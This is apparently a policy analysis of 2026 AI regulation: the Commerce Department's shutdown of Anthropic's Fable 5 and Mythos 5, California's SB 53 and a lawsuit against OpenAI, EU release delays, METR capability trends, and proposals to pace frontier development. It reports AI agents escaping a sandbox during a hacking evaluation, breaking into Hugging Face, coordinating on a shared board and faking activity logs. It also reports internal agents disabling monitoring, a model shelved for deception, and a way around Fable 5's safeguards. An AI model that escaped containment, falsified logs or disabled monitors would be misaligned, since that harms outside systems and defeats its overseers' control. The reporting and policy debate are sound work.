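Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. Lobbying had reportedly cut the review period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise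 mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

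Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. He threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, so Anthropic complied within about seven hours.

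Unlike the state legislatures, the Commerce Department needed no vote, public comment or technical standards, because it used export powers that Congress had already given it, or that it believed it had. It also had only one company to notify, and that company obeyed. One case isn't enough to determine how much of the speed came from narrow coverage and how much from acting without a legislature. Officials could have sent the same letter to ten developers that evening, but private letters would not have been a feasible way to run a broad rule for thousands of businesses.

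The seven hours also exclude some of the preparation. Officials had already been worrying about such models for two months, since Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model in April.

### How access returned

Lutnick loosened the restriction on Mythos 5 on 26 June, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and government agencies could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

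On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to report malicious activity to the government and to cooperate on protocols for these and future models. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to a group that *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at about 20 organisations. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers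 stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so access was limited for 13 days.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected partners | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions | About 20 organisations |
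| 1 July | Public | US institutions, with wider access under discussion | About 20 organisations |
| 9 July | Public | US institutions, with wider access under discussion | Public |

OpenAI received no licensing order. Critics think it agreed to limit its release because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that probably gave the government more leverage. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so the threat can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step, and in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default, because the process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others.

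### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters usually concern particular customers, and nobody had used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

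Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about such users, but it found no precedent for using the regulation against people from every country.

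The harder legal problem was whether using a model counts as an "export". Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology itself or its source code is released. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user receives answers to requests but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

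A possible government response was that access to a model's answers gradually gives away the technology through distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of using on its models. Harvard Law Review compared this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rules exclude object code. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* was more open to the government's case, noting that the export rules look broad at first glance and give BIS substantial flexibility.

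The government's legal theory was strongest for the part of the order that covered Anthropic's foreign employees and weakest for the part that cut off customers. Harvard Law Review concluded that an engineer who works directly with the weights probably does receive controlled technology. The employee restriction was also the only part of the order that affected research inside the company.

No court ruled on the restrictions. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. Legion's developers included Canadians working in Canada, who could no longer use the models. Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments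 on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

The order therefore survived only because it ended before a judge could examine it. Another article in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system for AI models that had no basis in statute, but the order's eighteen days were too short to test that prediction. A government restricting a developer for a year would have to expect a ruling, and Anthropic might bring the case itself because it would have far more at stake than in June.

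### What stopped and what continued

The order stopped people outside Anthropic from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and so did its competitors' models. Lutnick's licence requirement covered transfers of the two models to foreign nationals, but it didn't forbid Anthropic to train new models or to let its American employees use the existing ones.

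Anthropic trained a new safety system during the shutdown, so some training certainly continued. Other research almost certainly did too, although the company didn't say how much, or how many employees the ban on foreign staff affected. That ban lasted 14 days and was the only measure that directly restricted development. Chips freed from serving customers may have sped research up. Anthropic's next version, Claude Fable 5.1, was available by 1 September, two months after Fable 5 came back. It might have arrived a little earlier without the shutdown, but the timing doesn't suggest a long interruption.

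Even if the order had halted all of Anthropic's research for the full 18 days, the company's next hazardous capability would have come at most 18 days late. The capability's first appearance at any company would have been delayed only if no rival got there sooner, and OpenAI was close behind. GPT-5.6, which Axios' source described as having "Mythos-like" capability, was ready two weeks after the letter. Similarly, in Gan's model of three equal companies, restraining only one barely delayed the first arrival. The order did not delay the hacking abilities that caused the alarm, because Mythos 5 already had them. Chatham House likewise argued that clamping down just before release does nothing to slow the frontier of development.

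The threat of a sudden recall could affect what developers and customers do later. Fortune (2026) reported a warning that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue, and that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries. Delayed releases would give outside researchers less chance to test new models, and customers who switch to Chinese models help pay for development that no American rule covers.

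The shutdown led to changes in security. Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, to catch the method Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks that method in more than 99 percent of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company also planned to monitor reports of ways to bypass its safeguards around the clock, and invited outside researchers to submit them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious such a weakness is. The draft scale is based on how much ability the weakness gives an attacker, how many tasks it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is for others to find.

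These changes may have made Fable 5 safer, but the danger the government acted on is hard to judge. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. If so, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. The government published no evidence. It was separately worried about Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities Anthropic considered unmatched. Semafor reported that officials thought some of the organisations using Mythos 5 were too closely linked to China.

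Although the rule bound one developer, Anthropic, it also harmed users around the world. The company described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Legion said it had suffered "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, though a company seeking an emergency court order has reason to use strong words, and customers could still use somewhat weaker models. Britain's AI Security Institute, among those best placed to find the models' dangers, lost access while evaluating the two models. The European Union, which had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos, lost access days after Anthropic offered it.

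### A testing framework that nobody has published

The review promised in the executive order was ready by its deadline at the start of August. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. By September, groups on both the left and the right were asking for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that large AI companies had seen it, while the government had largely left out developers of open-source models. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

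Secrecy matters more because officials help choose who gets a new model first. Early access can be valuable to a bank that needs to fix its software, or to a company whose competitor doesn't have it. The executive order describes the choice as a collaboration between developers and the government. In June, Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations to his letter, and OpenAI told officials which partners it had picked. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warned that a president could secretly favour a political party or a friendly company in this way, but gave no example of it happening.

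Critics across the political spectrum, including the Center for American Progress on the left and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) on the right, call the arrangement licensing without published criteria. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created involuntary approval in practice. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Some observers also wondered whether the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models.

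After GPT-5.6 got what reporters called a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official added that companies decide when and how widely to release their models, and that tests and meetings with the government are voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A Commerce Department spokesman also defended the handling of Anthropic's case, saying the department had dealt with its security concerns in just two weeks. Review was formally voluntary for OpenAI, but not for Anthropic, which needed a licence and faced criminal penalties without one.

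Few of those involved think the government should have no power to intervene. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It wanted the same rules for all frontier developers. It objected to recalling a model over one narrow weakness, a standard it believed would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone.

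Even a fair and lawful review of this kind would do little to slow development, since a 30-day wait for testing delays a model's release but not its internal use. To slow development, the government would have to limit training or internal use. The executive order doesn't provide for either, and outsiders can't check whether the unpublished framework does.

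## What developers have done under the laws now in force

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. Over the same period AI models improved faster than before. OpenAI's models also broke into another company's computers, and California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it.

### Safety frameworks and weaker promises

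In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. SB 53 then allowed fines for large developers that break their own frameworks.

The law lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

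A promise to pause is the part of a framework most likely to slow development. If breaking it can lead to a fine, a cautious lawyer may advise the company to delete it. But SB 53 doesn't fully explain the weaker promises, because some of the changes came before it. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. That clause is about competition, so a rule requiring the same pause from every frontier developer would remove much of the reason for it.

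Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under it, claiming that OpenAI had violated the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, and no fine under the law is publicly known. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

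Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, even though SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence. The law keeps the reports confidential, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, doesn't have to publish anonymised totals until 2027. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out laws of this kind, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

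In Europe, developers can sign the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, so the public sees only part of what they do. No fine under these rules is publicly known, but the Commission has been able to impose one for only four months, which is too short to conclude that it won't.

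### The Hugging Face attack

The clearest test of SB 53 so far began with a safety evaluation. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software libraries. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then gained access to one OpenAI research computer after another and eventually found one that could connect to the internet.

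The models reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test. They broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs.

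| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an automated attacker broke in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 10 August | A state official tells legislators that SB 53 didn't require a report |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research publish their findings |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

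Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But at the August hearing Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack, in which nobody died or was injured, "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

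SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, and nobody asked the agents to fake their logs, so the attack was arguably reportable. Officials rejected that argument, and companies will probably follow the officials' reading. New York's and Illinois's laws define incidents in nearly the same way, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have made much difference.

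A duty to report this attack wouldn't have alerted the public much sooner anyway. OpenAI made its announcement five days after Hugging Face did, well within SB 53's 15-day limit. A duty to report earlier incidents could have mattered more, because it would have given the state several weeks' warning. Besides the irregular activity in May, agents hijacked a German website that month, in an incident Reuters later linked to OpenAI.

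An employee could also have warned the state, but SB 53 protects few employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law also gives officials no power to order a developer to stop testing, so even if they had received a full set of reports, OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop.

### Whether SB 1047 would have prevented it

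Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 1047, said the bill would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

They are probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have counted a model's autonomous behaviour as an incident, even without an injury, if nobody had requested it and it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk didn't apply to a model that a developer used only for training or "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could have argued that its hacking evaluation was exempt. The bill's shutdown requirement would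 have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had noticed the attack while it was happening.

Audits might have done more, because an auditor could have found the weakness in the sandbox or asked about the warnings in May. In the actual investigation, OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood Research could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check only compliance, so a company could pass even if its framework allows a badly isolated test.

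The attack changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, just under four months after the company's announcement. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second, a section of the Civil Code, lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which here means a danger to the public at large. Both laws apply to businesses of every kind.

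The state could still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. But the main accusations don't depend on SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents.

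OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

A group of 15 states also wants OpenAI to account for the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In California, Bonta had additional leverage through a binding agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025 when it restructured as a for-profit company. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging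 Face hack* (2026).

The strongest known state action against a frontier developer therefore rests on very broad laws. Their advantages over SB 53 were that they already existed, so nobody had to wait for a legislature, and that they have no compute threshold or detailed definition of an incident that could exclude a case. But they don't define a safe test in advance, so a judge has to decide afterwards what one looks like, in a case that may take years.

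Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. An order that restricted how OpenAI tests unreleased models might slow its research more than anything in SB 53 would. But it would bind only OpenAI, as the Commerce Department's June order bound only Anthropic, so competitors could continue their work.

### How fast models improved

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people on them or estimate how long people would need. They then run each model on the same tasks and fit a curve, which can be written as:

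chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the model's running time. A model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

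METR (2026) found that the longest horizon on its original tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold before. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, while the best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about one hour on the old ones.

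The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

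Models also do worse at real work than these figures suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts that extend METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This comparison is a good reason to distrust predictions that AI will soon do years of work alone, but it is no evidence that progress slowed when SB 53 took effect.

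A different measure, pretraining loss, tracks how well a model predicts text after its main training run and before reinforcement learning. For each token in a text the model hasn't seen, researchers record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower numbers are better, and perfect prediction would give a loss of 0.

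In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

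This needn't mean that AI as a whole is progressing seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump is largely OpenAI catching up with its own plans. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Two broader indexes of ability show no matching jump, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and loss doesn't measure this.

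The closest outside look at a developer's own research supports the same conclusion as the time horizons. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

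### What the acceleration says about narrow rules

These measurements make a large slowdown in 2026 very unlikely, but they could easily miss a small one. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a rule that delayed all progress by one month would leave it about 18 percent shorter on any given date. The error in METR's figures for how long tasks take people could be much larger than that. The effect of SB 53 is also hard to isolate because there is no comparable California without the law, and the faster trend began before it, when companies were spending far more on computing each year.

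The laws' requirements are the stronger reason to think they had little effect on speed. Writing a framework and filing a summary every three months occupies some lawyers and safety staff, but uses almost none of the chips or researchers that determine how fast models improve. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's general-purpose AI rules limit the size of a training run or how much AI research a company delegates to its models.

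For the same reason, the record of 2026 provides little evidence about whether a strict narrow rule would work. Extending disclosure duties to every software company in the world would not have made the frontier developers' training runs any smaller. To learn whether narrow coverage can slow development, a government would have to limit training or research only at the frontier companies, and none has done so for long enough to measure the result.

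### Delayed releases in Europe

Rules that delayed releases are better documented in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compares the date of each release in the United States with the dates in the EU and UK.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
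| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the model then ranked best | 71 days | None |

The 71-day wait was for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Software developers in Europe could use the model through its programming interface from the first day, so even this delay was partial.

GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. For example, Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. Models that handle images, sound or video faced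 more obstacles than those that handle only text.

Data protection law is very broad because it applies to any organisation that handles personal data. Competition law has delayed AI products too. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to rivals. EU iPhone users got the features in spring 2025, about five months after Americans. Critics suspected Apple of using the delay to pressure regulators.

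GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. Its data cover only ten months of the general-purpose rules and end before the Commission could impose fines, so this finding could change. Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, no company delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market, perhaps because regulators had clarified the data rules and companies had expanded their legal teams.

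Broad laws delayed far more releases in Europe than the narrow rules did, but delaying a release does not prevent hazardous development. Anthropic had already built Claude 3 Opus and could use it for research throughout the 71 days that Europeans waited for the web version.

### Models that companies held back themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the planned release of GPT-6.1.

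No known government order lay behind this decision. Legal pressure may still have contributed, since OpenAI could face a fine for breaking its own framework, and Bonta had opened his investigation weeks earlier. The embarrassment of the Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI a reason to be careful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that stricter internal requirements are slowing the company's releases, but no one has shown that SB 53 is doing so.

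A company can release models slowly while still developing them fast. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest models. Some wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

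A rule that applies only at release would give companies a reason to keep models internal, since a company could comply by not selling a model that failed a safety test and still use it for research. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a company waiting three months for approval would make as much progress as it previously made in six. Outsiders would not see that progress until a later, more capable model came out.

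Most of the EU's rules depend on a company putting a model on the market, which weakens their coverage of internal use. The AI Act excludes research and testing before that point, and a model used only for a company's internal processes can stay outside the general-purpose rules. SB 53 covers internal use, but it doesn't let officials order a company to stop using a model when a risk summary worries them.

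Internal use of AI agents has already produced the sort of behaviour that SB 53 is meant to bring to the state's attention. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this behaviour occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, it comes closer to the law's definition of a critical safety incident than the Hugging Face attack did. Any report OpenAI filed with the state would be confidential under SB 53.

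## Proposals to limit the pace of development at frontier companies

SB 53 and the European rules do not limit how large a model a frontier developer can train or how soon it can use that model for research. Since July 2026, researchers, company leaders and legislators have proposed limits on one or both. Like SB 53, these proposals would cover only a few companies, but they would be much stricter.

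### What the pacing letter asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By mid-September, 1,386 people had signed, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

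The signatories asked for the means to slow development later, not for a slowdown now, as the title suggests, and they didn't choose a mechanism. They also asked for an international effort, so their signatures aren't evidence of support for an American rule on American companies. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added a comment that pacing works "only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse.

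Unlike a survey of a random sample of employees, the petition also records only the people who agree. Nobody counted the employees who read it and declined to sign, so the 1,386 signatures don't show what percentage of employees agree. Some people may have signed because their bosses had, or stayed quiet because they feared their bosses' reaction. The petition is good evidence that leaders of several rival companies share the worry, but weak evidence of what a typical employee thinks.

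### Halting capability work or moving chips to other uses

Soon after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described several rules that the US government could apply to frontier companies. The simplest is a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models, including unreleased ones. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use their chips only for requests from outside customers and leave any spare chips idle. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that no chips were training models or running experiments, which is easier than judging whether an experiment is dangerous.

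During a halt, a company's staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and the company could stockpile training data to use once the halt ended. Safety research that needs chips would also stop unless the rule made an exception, which inspectors would then have to police. The AI Futures Project saw a halt as a stopgap until better rules were ready.

A less drastic rule could require a company to devote at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that it publishes. Serving customers would keep revenue coming in. Much research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far better than any regulator which one it is after. The publication requirement is meant to solve this problem. If a company has to publish its code and results, any capability research it does with the safety share also helps its competitors,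 so it has little reason to do it.

Auditors with wide access to the company's systems would check that its customers were real. A company could still try to evade the limits by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's model and then taking the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers send them. It thought interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to catch cheating if the penalties were harsh.

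Requiring companies to publish their safety work may make it less useful for the models that matter most, because a company won't want to run safety experiments on its best model designs if it has to reveal them. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve some secrecy. It would also start with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to do no great harm if companies used it all for capability research, and raise the share once the system worked.

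### What a limit of 5 percent would do

Suppose a company spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research. If 70 percent must serve customers and 25 percent must go to safety, only 5 percent remains, a tenfold cut. If the company's total compute triples every year, its capability research will be back to the original amount of compute after:

years = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

The rule would still have an effect at that point, because without it the company would have ten times as much research compute. With steady growth, the rule keeps the company's research compute about 2.1 years behind where it would have been.

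Some of the published safety research would also help capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumed that it would help as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In that case, the cut is only fivefold, and the lag is about a year and a half.

A lag of two years in compute need not mean a lag of two years in capability. A company that loses nine tenths of its research chips will drop its least promising experiments first, and it can test many ideas on smaller models. It also keeps its researchers and its access to published work. A simple way to express this is:

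research speed = (new compute / old compute)^α

The exponent α measures how strongly research depends on compute. The values in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| α | Speed after a tenfold cut | Speed after a fivefold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 45% |
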